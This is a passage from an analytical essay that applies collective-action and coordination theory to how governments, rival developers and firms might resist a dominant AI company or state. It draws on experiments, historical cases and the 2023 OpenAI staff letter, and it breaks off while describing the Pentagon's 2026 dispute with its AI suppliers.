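The result of a collective effort may depend on the sum of contributions, as accounts of Olson's argument usually assume. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that it may instead depend on the smallest or largest contribution. Some efforts also need a minimum number of participants. Different ways of resisting an AI leader follow different rules.

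| What counts | Examples of resistance | Whose decision matters most |
|---|---|---|
| The total | Pooling computing capacity, funding a shared laboratory, boycotting the leader's products | The holders that gain most relative to their costs |
| The best single contribution | Building one competitive open model, winning a case to break up the leader | The most capable holder that is willing to act |
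| The weakest link | Denying the leader a chip that any one supplier could provide | The least willing supplier |
| A minimum number | A general strike, a blocking vote, a coalition big enough to outweigh the leader | The holder whose joining completes the number |

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, analyzed who contributes effort under the first three rules. When total effort counts, the actor with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work in the simplest model. Adding identical members leaves the total unchanged, although the ideal amount of effort rises. The actor with the highest ratio also does the work when only the best effort counts.

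Under the weakest-link rule, the least motivated member sets the level of effort for everyone, since the others gain nothing by exceeding it. A larger group is more likely to include a reluctant member. If each of twelve suppliers independently has a 95% chance of keeping to an embargo, the chance that all twelve do is only 54%.

Under the weakest-link rule, a member that free-rides also spoils the result for itself, so it has less temptation to do so. Harrison and Hirshleifer predicted the least free-riding under this rule and the most under the best-shot rule, and the experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed their predictions. An embargo may still fail, because a supplier that doesn't feel threatened by the leader has no reason to give up the sale.

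Varian also found that when the outcome depends on total contributions, an actor that moves first can sometimes contribute nothing and leave the next actor to contribute everything. An AI holder with a fairly large stake might therefore announce early that it will stay neutral, hoping that another holder with a similar stake will feel obliged to act.

### When a minimum number must join

The farmer in Olson's example doesn't pay his dues because they would almost certainly make no difference. But when success requires a minimum number of contributors, a single contribution may decide the outcome, so contributing can be rational even for a selfish actor.

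In the example of the twelve holders, where nine members outweigh the leader, a holder's choice decides the outcome only if exactly eight of the other eleven join. A holder loses 10 by joining and would lose 100 under domination, so joining is worthwhile when the chance of being decisive is above 10%. If each of the others joins independently with a probability of 30%, that chance is below 1% and joining is not worthwhile. At 70% it is about 26%, and joining is clearly worthwhile. At 95% it falls to about 1%, and the holder can rely on the others to resist.

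If all twelve behave alike, this leads to one of two stable outcomes. Either nobody joins, or each joins with about 88% probability and the coalition reaches nine members more than 95% of the time. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. An assurance contract, which refunds contributors if too few join, would make joining less risky.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a well-known experiment with the same kind of incentive. Each group had six people, who started with €40 apiece and together had to contribute €120 over ten rounds to avert a simulated climate disaster. In the harshest version, if a group failed, each member had a 90% chance of losing all their remaining money. If the other five each paid a fair share of €20, a player who did the same would keep €20, while a player who paid nothing would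 leave the group €20 short and keep €4 on average. Anyone who expected exactly fair shares from the others would therefore do better by paying, yet only about half of the groups reached the target.

Larger groups find it harder to reach a shared target. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, ran a similar game with 351 students in Kunming, China. Without communication, a little over 50% of groups of three reached the target, against just over 30% of groups of seven and about 10% of groups of eleven. Among groups whose members could answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected to succeed, the rates were over 90%, about 60% and about 20%. Results were very similar with volunteers from northern China and with an international group from 33 countries. Communication had little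 effect on committed free-riders, but it kept the others contributing when the group fell behind.

AI holders would also have to guess how much resistance is enough. In experiments reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, groups that knew where a dangerous threshold lay were almost certain to avoid it, even if members were unsure how bad crossing it would be. When they didn't know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed. *All It Takes Is One* (2021), however, found that uncertainty about the threshold didn't reduce contributions when they were added together. The uncertainty was particularly damaging under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can make up for one low contributor, and non-binding pledges helped.

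The two results conflict for efforts that depend on total contributions, so it isn't clear how badly uncertainty would hurt a coalition that pools computing capacity. But the leader would have good reason to hide its own capacity, because rivals who don't know whether they need nine members or eleven can't tell whose participation is decisive.

### Do larger groups contribute less?

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, tested Olson's claim about large groups directly. They linked laboratories at four German universities so that up to 100 people could play together. Their experiments had 5,160 participants in all. In each of ten rounds, players received €1.20 each and could put some of it into a common fund. In one version with groups of 100, every euro in the fund paid each member 4 cents, so a contributor lost 96 cents on each euro while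 the group received about €4.

A selfish player would contribute nothing, but these groups contributed 22.8% of their money on average. Groups of eight, with a return of 25 cents per euro to each member, contributed 26.9%, which was not a statistically significant difference from 22.8%. Contributions fell to 13.4% when the return in groups of 100 fell to 2 cents. Weimann and colleagues think that people contribute when the advantage of mutual cooperation is obvious to everyone.

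Contributions also fell over time. In the groups of 100 with the 4-cent return, they started at 39.1% and ended at 7.7%. Olson's prediction was inaccurate for the first round but close by the tenth, which is a bad sign for any resistance that has to last for years.

*Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision* (Diederich et al., 2016) found a small advantage for large groups. Among 1,110 people from the general population, increasing group size from 10 to 100 raised efficiency by 10%. Contributions started at similar levels but declined more slowly in larger groups.

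Whether larger groups cooperate more depends on how the benefits change as the group grows. *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) compared groups of 4 and 40 in two games. In a public-goods game where each contribution of 10 cents returned 5 cents to every member, the larger groups contributed more, which makes sense because each contribution produced $2 for a group of 40 but only 20 cents for a group of 4. In a many-player prisoner's dilemma, the larger groups cooperated less.

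This exposes a weakness in the worked example at the start, which divided a fixed total benefit of 100 among more and more members. That suits a prize such as a subsidy, but freedom from domination works differently. A state that keeps its independence loses nothing when nine other states keep theirs, so each member's gain need not shrink as the group grows.

The sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver built a rival theory partly on this point, arguing that collective action needs a *critical mass*. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) describes this as a minimum number of people or amount of money. A few unusually interested and well-resourced members can provide it, and a larger group is more likely to contain them if success takes no more resources when more people benefit. If one AI holder in twenty would be willing to act alone, a group of five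 has a 23% chance of including at least one such holder, and a group of 100 has a 99% chance.

A few members may also gain by sharing a cost that none would pay alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that a subgroup much smaller than the whole may benefit even if only its members pay. In the group of ten equal members, three could divide the cost of 20, pay about 7 each and gain 10 each. But the three would have to agree among themselves, and if they stopped paying to punish the seven free-riders, they would hurt themselves too.

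The political scientist Elinor Ostrom also objected to Olson's pessimism. She studied communities that had managed shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations by making their own rules, watching each other and punishing cheats. Wang and colleagues credit her work with drawing attention to communication, which roughly doubled success in their experiment. AI holders can talk to each other, but they are much less likely to have generations to build trust or to be able to see inside each other's data centres.

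Marwell and Oliver's objection seems the strongest when the threat comes from an AI leader. It implies that the number of AI holders matters less than whether a few of them have the motive and the means to begin. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, adds that politics, technology and culture also determine how many groups are privileged. If organising or resisting became easier, a latent group could therefore become a privileged one.

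### Who has enough at stake to move first

An AI holder will act alone if its stake, multiplied by how much its action raises the chance of success, is greater than the cost of acting. By that test, an ordinary member of the twelve would need a stake of more than 200, twice what it has. If the home government's court case raised the chance by 30 percentage points at the same cost of 10, a stake of 34 would be enough.

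The leader's home government is the most likely to move first, because it stands to lose its authority and can act without waiting for allies. This assumes the leader hasn't already won over the officials who would have to decide. If the leader is itself a government, its courts, legislature and army would be in the best position to act, followed by other great powers.

Rival developers close to the frontier would probably act early too, because they would lose their markets if the leader became dominant, and they profit from building competing models whether or not anyone else resists. Like Portugal in NATO, they would contribute to the common effort while pursuing their own aims. They are less likely to pay for resistance that brings in no revenue, such as lawsuits on behalf of the leader's customers.

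A firm that makes an essential component could cut off the leader's supply, but it may not have enough incentive to do so. If cutting off the leader raised the chance of successful resistance by 20 percentage points but cost the firm 30 units in lost sales, the firm would benefit only if successful resistance were worth more than 150 units to it. Governments could change the firm's decision by compensating it, which may be much cheaper than building a rival to the leader's system.

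Middle powers have much to lose, but most could do little alone. They are more likely to join once a large state has moved or when they can see that a coalition needs only a few more members. Most firms and citizens belong to latent groups and would need selective incentives to act, or leaders willing to bear the early burden.

The leader's own employees are an exception among citizens. Reis argues that AI researchers and engineers have bargaining power because demand for them is high and supply is limited, and notes that Google employees pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon project. But she reports signs that such resistance has weakened in recent years. Employees would also lose much of their bargaining power if AI could do their jobs.

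There may be only a few likely first movers, which would make it easier for the leader to concentrate its threats and side payments on them.

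## Common knowledge and the thresholds at which people join

An AI holder with enough at stake to resist may still do nothing because it doesn't expect others to resist. Most holders would be safer in a large coalition than a small one, since a leader can punish one rebellious customer more easily than a hundred. A holder's *joining threshold* is the number or share of others who must already be resisting before it will join. A group of holders who are all willing to resist can fail to act indefinitely if each waits for the others.

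### A crowd of a hundred

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. One has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone. Another has a threshold of 1 and will join once one other person is rioting, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

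Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first rioter still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends with one person. The two crowds are almost identical, yet Granovetter expected newspapers to describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. He concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what they end up doing together.

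Let F(r) be the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. If a share r has joined so far, a share F(r) will have joined by the next period, and the process stops when F(r) = r.

Suppose the twelve holders in the earlier example have thresholds from 0 to 11, with the home government at 0, so that all twelve join. If the leader persuades the holder with threshold 1 to wait for one more holder to join, the government acts alone. Persuading the holder with threshold 9 to wait would achieve much less, because nine holders would already have joined, and nine outweigh the leader. The leader therefore gains most by persuading whoever would join second or third to wait.

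Real coalitions may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result of Granovetter's model less sensitive to the exact thresholds. In the altered crowd, the riot would still spread if someone with a threshold of 2 joined on impulse after the first window broke.

### Hidden opposition and public events

People cannot look up one another's thresholds, and they often conceal their own. Timur Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it for as long as the opposition seems weak, which the economist called *preference falsification*. A government that looks unshakeable may therefore lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size. Firms that rent their AI from the leader have a similar reason to praise the leader in public, especially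 if the leader can read their messages, so public calm among these firms is poor evidence that they are content.

Even if each holder learns privately that the others are unhappy, it may not act. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes a classic puzzle about two divisions of an army that cannot easily communicate. They win if both attack, but a division that attacks alone will lose badly. A general who sends a message doesn't know whether it arrived. The other general can confirm it, but then doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived. However many messages they exchange, the sender of the last one faces the same doubt, so the generals never have common knowledge of the plan.

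Common knowledge usually comes from public events. In *Rational Ritual*, Chwe (2001) argued that rallies and ceremonies help produce it, and that people are more willing to support an authority, or a movement against one, when others do. The journalist Virginia Postrel gives the example of a presidential inauguration, where everyone watching knows everyone else is watching too.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. Participants read stories about two characters who knew of an event such as a car crash. When the characters saw it together, participants were on average 88% confident that both characters knew about it, and still 73% confident about beliefs with six layers of "she knows that he knows". They were far less confident about the deeper layers when one character had learned of it privately. But in 23% of those private cases, they wrongly accepted unlimited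 layers as justified. So some people will assume that others are ready to act when they aren't.

If an intelligence agency privately warned each of the twelve about the leader, each would be unsure whether the others believed the warning. A televised hearing with the same evidence would remove much of that doubt. Public events can also help the leader. Malis and Smith (2022) model a foreign leader's visit as a public signal of a regime's strength. If the visitor has very precise information, citizens defer to the visitor's judgment and do not rebel. A signing ceremony at which twenty governments adopt the leader's AI could discourage resistance in the same way.

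### What counts as a transgression

The holders must also agree on which acts call for a response. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treated restraining a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can abuse one group as long as enough others remain loyal. If the groups disagree about which acts are abuses, each may face the ruler alone. Limits on power last only if they are *self-enforcing*, meaning that officials obey them because they expect to lose power otherwise. Weingast thought citizens would struggle to agree on such limits without some central guidance, because their situations and interests differ.

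Ordinary people can punish a wrongdoer by withdrawing cooperation, but Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that they need a shared scheme for deciding what deserves punishment. An institution can supply one without having any power to punish. In their model, this works only if the institution has certain features, including stability, openness, universality and clarity.

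### The price of joining

Economists study these problems with a *global game of regime change*, in which people decide whether to attack a regime without knowing exactly how strong it is. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) begins with a standard version, in which a very large number of people choose at the same time. The regime falls if the share who attack is at least θ, the regime's strength. Each attacker loses *c*, a number between 0 and 1, and receives 1 if the regime falls, which leaves 1 − *c* after a success and −*c* after a failure. Anyone who stays out gets 0, so attacking is worthwhile for someone who thinks the regime will fall with a probability of at least *c*.

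If everyone knows θ exactly, and it lies between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which people all do the same thing. In one, everyone attacks and the regime falls, and in the other, nobody attacks and it survives.

Suppose instead that each person has a private estimate of θ with a small error. If these estimates are precise enough compared with the information everyone shares, only one equilibrium remains, in which people attack when their estimate is below a cut-off. Someone whose estimate is at the cut-off can't tell whether most other estimates are higher or lower. As the errors shrink, every share of attackers from 0% to 100% seems about equally likely to them, so the chance that the share reaches θ is 1 − θ. They are indifferent when 1 − θ = *c*. Regimes with a strength below 1 − *c* therefore fall, and stronger ones survive.

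A small change in the personal cost of joining can therefore decide whether a regime falls. A regime with strength 0.6, for example, falls if 60% of the population attacks it. If the cost is 0.39, nearly everyone attacks and the regime falls, but if it is 0.41, almost nobody does. The increase alone hardly matters to any one person, but each knows that the others face it too and so expects fewer of them to attack, which makes attacking riskier still.

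Similar reasoning applies to the twelve holders if each has a slightly different estimate of the leader's strength and it takes about nine to win. A holder whose estimate leaves it undecided between joining and staying out treats any number of other participants, from none to eleven, as equally likely. At least eight others join in four of those twelve cases, so the holder joins if the cost is less than a third of the gain. With the original cost of 10 and gain of 100, the holders resist. The leader could prevent this by threatening their contracts to raise the cost to 34, which is far less than the 100 each holder would lose under domination. The holders could protect their coalition by compensating members for part of what they lose by joining.

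The model leaves out free-riding because only people who attack get the reward. This assumption is reasonable for a holder that wants contracts or influence from the winning side, but unrealistic for one that only wants its independence, which it would keep whether or not it had helped.

A leader that makes resistance harder also reveals information about itself. In Lukyanov's *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (2025), such a move helps a strong regime but hurts a weak one when people's private information is relatively imprecise. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006), in *Signaling in a Global Game*, found that the information a defender's actions reveal can bring back multiple equilibria, so the outcome again depends on what people expect. Threats from the leader might therefore frighten its customers or convince them that it is worried.

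Angeletos and colleagues found that when people can attack a regime repeatedly, surviving an attack proves that the regime isn't very weak. It is then always an equilibrium for nobody to attack again, and another attack becomes possible only after people have received enough new information. If the home government brings a weak case against the leader and loses, the loss may discourage the others for some time while the leader keeps growing.

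### Leipzig and Hong Kong

In June 1953 some 500,000 East Germans joined a revolt, which the government violently suppressed. Mass demonstrations then disappeared for 36 years. On 4 September 1989, around 1,200 people gathered at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Three weeks later, the first of thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations took place. Turnout passed 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later, as Susanne Lohmann (1997) recounts in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*.

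In an earlier study, *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, Lohmann interpreted 42 Monday demonstrations from 1989 to 1991 as an *informational cascade*. People saw how many others marched, learned from this how bad the regime was, and then decided whether to march themselves. On her account, turnout had the most influence when it was higher than people expected, and moderate participants had more influence than known extremists.

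Growth from 1,200 to 300,000 in nine weeks looks like a cascade, but it is harder to say which kind. People may have learned about the regime from the crowds, as Lohmann thinks, or felt safer in them, as in Granovetter's model. Joining probably also came to seem less risky. Opp, Voss and Gern (1995) report in *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* that thousands gathered in the city centre on 9 October without any group having organised them, and that the government did not attempt a crackdown.

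In late 1990 the sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp also surveyed people in Leipzig with Voss and Gern, and the three argued that protesters had joined because they overestimated their own influence. In her 1997 review of the book, Lohmann objected that the protesters already knew they had won when they were surveyed, so their memories were a poor guide to what they had believed. She also showed that people with accurate beliefs may revolt or stay at home, depending on what they expect of each other. The same is true of the twelve holders who need nine members. Opp replied that one can learn much more about the protesters' attitudes from the surveys than from her formal model, whose assumptions he considered unrealistic.

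Researchers usually study such movements only after they succeed, which makes cascades look more common than they are. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, avoided this problem by starting their experiment before a protest. In June 2016 they asked students at a Hong Kong university whether they planned to join the pro-democracy march on 1 July, and how many of the other students surveyed they thought would. The day before the march, they told a random two-thirds of the students that 17% of those surveyed planned to attend. Two weeks after the march they asked who had gone, and 1,234 students completed all three parts.

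Students who learned that more people were planning to go to the protest than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, so protesters don't always encourage each other.

| Students' original guess | Attended without the information | Attended with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Cantoni and colleagues suggest three reasons. Students may have thought that a large march could manage without them. They believed that larger marches were more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a crackdown. And some may have wanted to show their friends how committed they were, which joining a small march does better.

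Only 37 of the students marched, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The drop among students who had guessed too low was significant only at the 10% level, but the rise among those who had guessed too high was much clearer. Cantoni and colleagues also warn against applying the result everywhere. The march was one of a long annual series, in a city whose government then protected basic rights of assembly. They think people may encourage each other more in a single confrontation that will either remove a dictator or crush the movement.

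News that others have joined could therefore make an AI holder more or less likely to join. A middle power that hears six governments are funding a shared laboratory may decide not to contribute. But it might join a boycott of the leader after hearing that six others had, if the boycott needs seven members and there is unlikely to be a second chance.

Another Hong Kong experiment gives a reason to begin with small joint actions. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, used indirect payments to get randomly chosen students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to go to another a year later, although their political beliefs hadn't changed.

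### The OpenAI letter

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, employees were circulating a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Around 500 people signed at first and more than 700 had signed by that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit* (2023). By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees had signed, as The Irish Times reported in *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), and Altman was back within days.

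The signatures were visible. Gulf News reported that the signatories included Mira Murati, whom the board had just chosen as interim chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. The first 500 signatories made up about 65% of the staff, so anyone willing to sign once 60% of their colleagues had signed could do so immediately.

The signers also took unusually little risk. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone, and Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive had offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. In the global game, such offers bring *c* close to zero, and almost any regime falls when *c* is that low.

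The near-unanimous signing may exaggerate how much the staff agreed. Sohail, writing for the technology site Wccftech, relayed a former employee's claim that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, as well as a report that some people felt pressured to sign. Public signatures also reveal who refused, so people may hide their doubts about a popular revolt just as they hide their dislike of a strong government.

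The episode is evidence that people inside an AI company can coordinate within a day. It is much weaker evidence that they would restrain an aspiring dominant actor, since the signers helped a chief executive defeat the board whose job was to oversee him.

### Where to draw the line

OpenAI's staff had one sudden event to react to and one demand to make. An AI leader may never give its rivals such a clear occasion to act. Its dominance can grow through slightly better models, slightly worse terms for outsiders and a slowly rising share of the world's computing capacity. None of these changes is an obvious *focal point*, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a choice that people can settle on without discussion because it stands out.

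Slow changes inside technology companies have drawn weaker responses. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes a pattern in which executives gradually lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, a few employees speak out, and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation. Goldman's *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025) reports that just over 30 people, nine of them former employees, signed an open letter in April 2025 objecting to OpenAI's planned change of corporate structure. The comparison with 2023 is rough because the later letter came from outside the company and appealed to state officials.

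The twelve holders can lose just because their private limits differ. Suppose the leader's capacity grows steadily from 40 to 60 over a year, and one more holder reaches its limit and begins to resist each month. After nine months, nine holders with a combined capacity of 45 face a leader with 55. When the last one joins at the end of the year, they only tie the leader at 60. If all twelve had agreed to act when the leader reached 45, they would have outweighed it by 60 to 45 after three months.

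The clearest lines tend to be crossed late. Demanding a veto over AI law or openly defying a court is public and hard to excuse, but a careful leader would wait until it was strong before doing either. A limit on computing capacity could apply much earlier, but the leader might stay just below it and get more from each chip, and outsiders can't easily see what its data centres contain. Capability is even harder to use as a line, because test scores improve gradually and a developer can keep its best model in-house.

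Access may be the best compromise. In the example, the leader stops selling its newest system in January, months before it makes any demands. Rival developers would probably notice first, and customers would eventually notice too. But a developer can have good reasons to hold back a model, such as preventing misuse, so the twelve might disagree about whether this was a bid for power.

An institution could create the public event that gradual growth lacks. If an inspectorate published every large developer's computing capacity on the same day each quarter, along with which of the developer's models outsiders could use, all the holders would learn this together. Governments could agree by treaty how to respond to the figures. By Hadfield and Weingast's criteria, the rule for responding should be clear, stable and the same for every developer. Such a rule would also be easier for holders with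 different interests to support.

Publication also has risks. Precise public information can help people coordinate on giving up as well as on resisting, so a report that the leader had reached 58% might persuade everyone that it was too late. If the leader crossed an agreed line and nobody responded, all twelve would learn at once that the others were unwilling to act.

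## How a dominant actor splits a coalition

AI holders who agree on when to act can still fail if the leader pays some of them to stay out. Economists have shown that these payments can cost the leader almost nothing, even though the holders together usually have more to lose than the leader has to gain.

### Three members and one buyer

Suppose A, B and C form a coalition against a leader, and the coalition succeeds if at least two of them stay in. Success is worth 9 to each of the three, including any that left. Blocking the coalition is worth 20 to the leader. To do so, the leader needs two of the three to sign an agreement to leave.

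If the leader offers A and B slightly more than 9 each at the same time, each gains by signing, whatever the other does. The leader pays about 18 for something worth 20 to it. Together the three members lose 27 and get about 18 back, so C, which received no offer, bears the whole remaining loss.

The leader does much better by approaching the holders one at a time, if everyone can see each answer and nobody can change it later. A knows that if it refuses, the leader will still buy B and C for 18, because that is less than 20. The coalition would fail and A would get nothing, so A signs for a token payment. B knows that if it refuses, the leader will pay C 9, so B also signs for a token payment. These token payments are enough because A and B know the leader would pay the larger amounts if they refused.

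If blocking the coalition were worth only 15 to the leader, the leader could not afford to pay both B and C after A refused. A's refusal would therefore save the coalition, so the leader would have to pay A the full 9. B would still sign for a token payment, because the leader could turn to C if B refused. The coalition is safe only if blocking it is worth less than 9 to the leader, a third of what the members together stand to lose.

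This reasoning comes from a dispute over whether a monopolist could profitably pay customers to shun a rival. Economists of the Chicago School argued that it could not, because monopoly prices cost customers more than they earn the seller. In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) replied that this argument fails when the rival needs a minimum number of customers to cover its costs. In their example, a monopolist must sign up 90 of 100 customers to keep a rival out. Each customer loses 14 from the monopoly, and the monopolist earns 10 from each. Fully compensating 90 customers would cost 1,260 and bring in only 1,000. But once 70 have signed, the monopolist can pay 280 for the last 20 it needs and secure 300 in profit from the 30 customers who remain. The ten customers before those 20 can foresee this, so they sign for nothing, and the same reasoning applies all the way back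 to the first customer.

Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston later corrected parts of this analysis and put more weight on the seller's ability to offer different customers different terms. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) welcomed the correction in a reply and stressed that using such contracts to exclude rivals is profitable only under limited conditions.

In 2004, Daron Acemoglu, James Robinson and Thierry Verdier used a similar idea to explain how dictators such as Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire stayed in power while impoverishing most of the country. In their model, if one group tries to remove the ruler, he can pay another group to side with him. Each group expects this, so none tries, and the ruler keeps most of the money. Natural resources and foreign aid help the ruler by funding these bribes. An AI leader's revenues could also fund them.

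The leader may not need to approach members in turn. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) describes an offer that works when everyone decides at once. The leader would promise A, B and C a penny each for leaving, plus 9 if exactly one other member also leaves, since their own departure would then be decisive. A member whose choice makes no difference gains a penny by leaving, and a member whose choice is decisive gets full compensation, so all three leave. Because no single departure was decisive, the leader pays three pennies in total.

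### What the result depends on

The leader's main advantage is that the three members bargain with it separately. If A, B and C could bargain jointly, they would want at least 27 to disband, but the leader would offer at most 20.

A ban on separate deals can work almost as well. Suppose each member deposits a bond of 11 that it loses if it signs one. Even a member that is sure the coalition will fail now wants 11 to leave, so two signatures cost the leader at least 22 and it gives up. Dal Bó notes that such contracts need wealthy members and someone to enforce them, and suggests that political parties partly serve this purpose for legislators. Bribery also costs more when voters can punish a legislator for a bad vote. A company's customers or employees might similarly punish it for leaving a coalition.

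The number of members the coalition needs matters too.

| The coalition succeeds with | Signatures the leader needs | Cost if it compensates each signer in full | Cost if it approaches them in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 3 | 27, so it gives up | 27, so it gives up |
| Any two of the three | 2 | 18 | Almost nothing |
| All three | 1 | 9 | Almost nothing |

Adding members does not give the same protection if the share who must take part stays the same. The leader in the example of the twelve needs four holders to stay out. If it is willing to pay four of them their full 100 each, any holder it approaches early can see that if they refuse, it will make the offer to someone else. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2019), in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, likewise found that larger committees are cheaper to buy. The cheapest method in their model is to publicly offer small bribes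 to a large majority, each of whom accepts because the others will. Committees cost more to buy when a proposal needs a large majority and the members differ from one another.

Theorists disagree about how much communication helps. Rasmusen and colleagues thought exclusion was unlikely if customers could talk easily, because all customers prefer that everyone refuse. In Dal Bó's model, talk alone can't stop the bribes from working, because leaving is each member's best choice even after they have all promised to stay. Who is right depends on what the leader can offer.

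*Naked Exclusion* (Landeo and Spier, 2009) reports experiments in which letting buyers communicate made exclusion less likely when the seller had to offer them all the same terms. When buyers could communicate but the seller could offer them different terms, the seller turned to divide-and-conquer offers and exclusion became more likely. A rule requiring the leader to offer all its customers the same terms could therefore help them stay together.

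In another experiment, *Naked Exclusion* (Boone, Müller and Suetens) found that unequal offers increased exclusion only when the seller could make them one after another and in secret. Unequal offers didn't make exclusion significantly cheaper, and buyers were more likely to accept larger payments. People probably want more than a token sum to betray a coalition, even when in theory they should accept it.

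Secrecy can also work against the leader. Suppose A has signed, and B thinks there is a 50% chance that C has secretly bound itself to refuse. B's refusal then has a 50% chance of saving the coalition, so B won't sign for less than 4.5. The members should therefore hide their pledges from the leader, but tell each other about every offer they receive.

Two other assumptions favour the leader. The first is that it makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, but a member whose signature it needed could hold out for nearly all of the leader's gain. The second is that members believe the leader will pay, which is doubtful if the payment is due after it has won.

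### Wedges between states

Governments have long tried to prevent or break up alliances against them, as the Chinese state of Qin did by bribing its rivals' ministers. Political scientists call this a *wedge strategy*. Crawford (2011) argues in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions* that the wedge strategies most likely to have significant effects use *selective accommodation*, meaning concessions or other rewards for some opponents but not others. An expansionist state can use rewards to persuade states that might oppose it to leave the resistance to others, join its side or try to stay out of the conflict. A state defending itself can use them to keep a lesser threat from joining the main one.

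Germany used the strategy successfully in 1939, when Britain and France were trying to bring the Soviet Union into an alliance to protect Poland. As Crawford explains in *Germany Divides the USSR from Britain and France, 1939*, Hitler thought he needed Soviet neutrality to win if the western powers fought, because it would weaken their blockade. He also hoped the shock of a German-Soviet deal would make them abandon Poland. Germany could offer Moscow strategic gains that the Allies could not, and it asked for little in return, since the Soviet Union had not yet committed to either side. Germany's only formal ally, Italy, was weak and favoured the deal.

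Britain tried something similar with Italy in the late 1930s, to keep it away from Germany. In 1938 it agreed to recognise Italy's conquest of Ethiopia. But Mussolini wanted an empire around the Mediterranean and in Africa, largely by displacing Britain and France. Germany could support that ambition in a way that Britain could not. Italy allied itself with Germany in May 1939 and, after nine months of neutrality, entered the war in June 1940.

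Persuading a state to do nothing is usually easier than persuading it to change sides, which should help an AI leader. The leader can succeed by convincing a middle power not to fund a rival laboratory, or a chip supplier not to join an embargo. But a state that accepts a side deal takes the same risk as in the "Vassal's Wager", that the stronger side will later break its word. Germany invaded the Soviet Union 22 months after their non-aggression pact, once it had defeated France.

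Threats can split alliances too. Izumikawa objected that Crawford's account favours rewards too strongly, because many historical cases contradict it. In his theory, states usually prefer to divide their opponents with rewards, but turn to coercion when they see a grave threat.

### What an AI leader can offer or withhold

A leading state could use everything in the table below. A leading company would rely mainly on models, investment and any chips it controls.

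| What the leader controls | Reward for staying out | Penalty for joining |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Early or cheap use of its newest system | Slower service, an older model or none |
| Chips | A guaranteed share of a scarce supply | Long delays or a ban on exports |
| Investment | A data centre, a shareholding or a large order | The loss of a planned project |
| Security guarantees | Protection from military attack or cyberattack | An end to that protection |
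| Exemptions | Relief from tariffs, sanctions or limits on use | Strict enforcement |

Model access is an especially convenient side payment. Serving one more customer costs the leader little compared with what the customer may gain, so the leader can afford to make many offers. It can also renew access month by month, on the condition that the customer stays out of the coalition. A government can cut off models quickly, as the United States did with export controls in June 2026. The chip company Nvidia has made deals with members of alliances that compete with it.

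Investment is harder to take back, so a country that already hosts the leader's data centre has less to fear from a broken promise, though it may still need the leader to supply the software.

### The Pentagon and its AI suppliers

In early 2026 a powerful buyer, the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), pressed several competing AI companies to accept its terms. Anthropic had worked closely with the department. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks.

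Anthropic would not allow its model, Claude, to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. But the department wanted its AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use".

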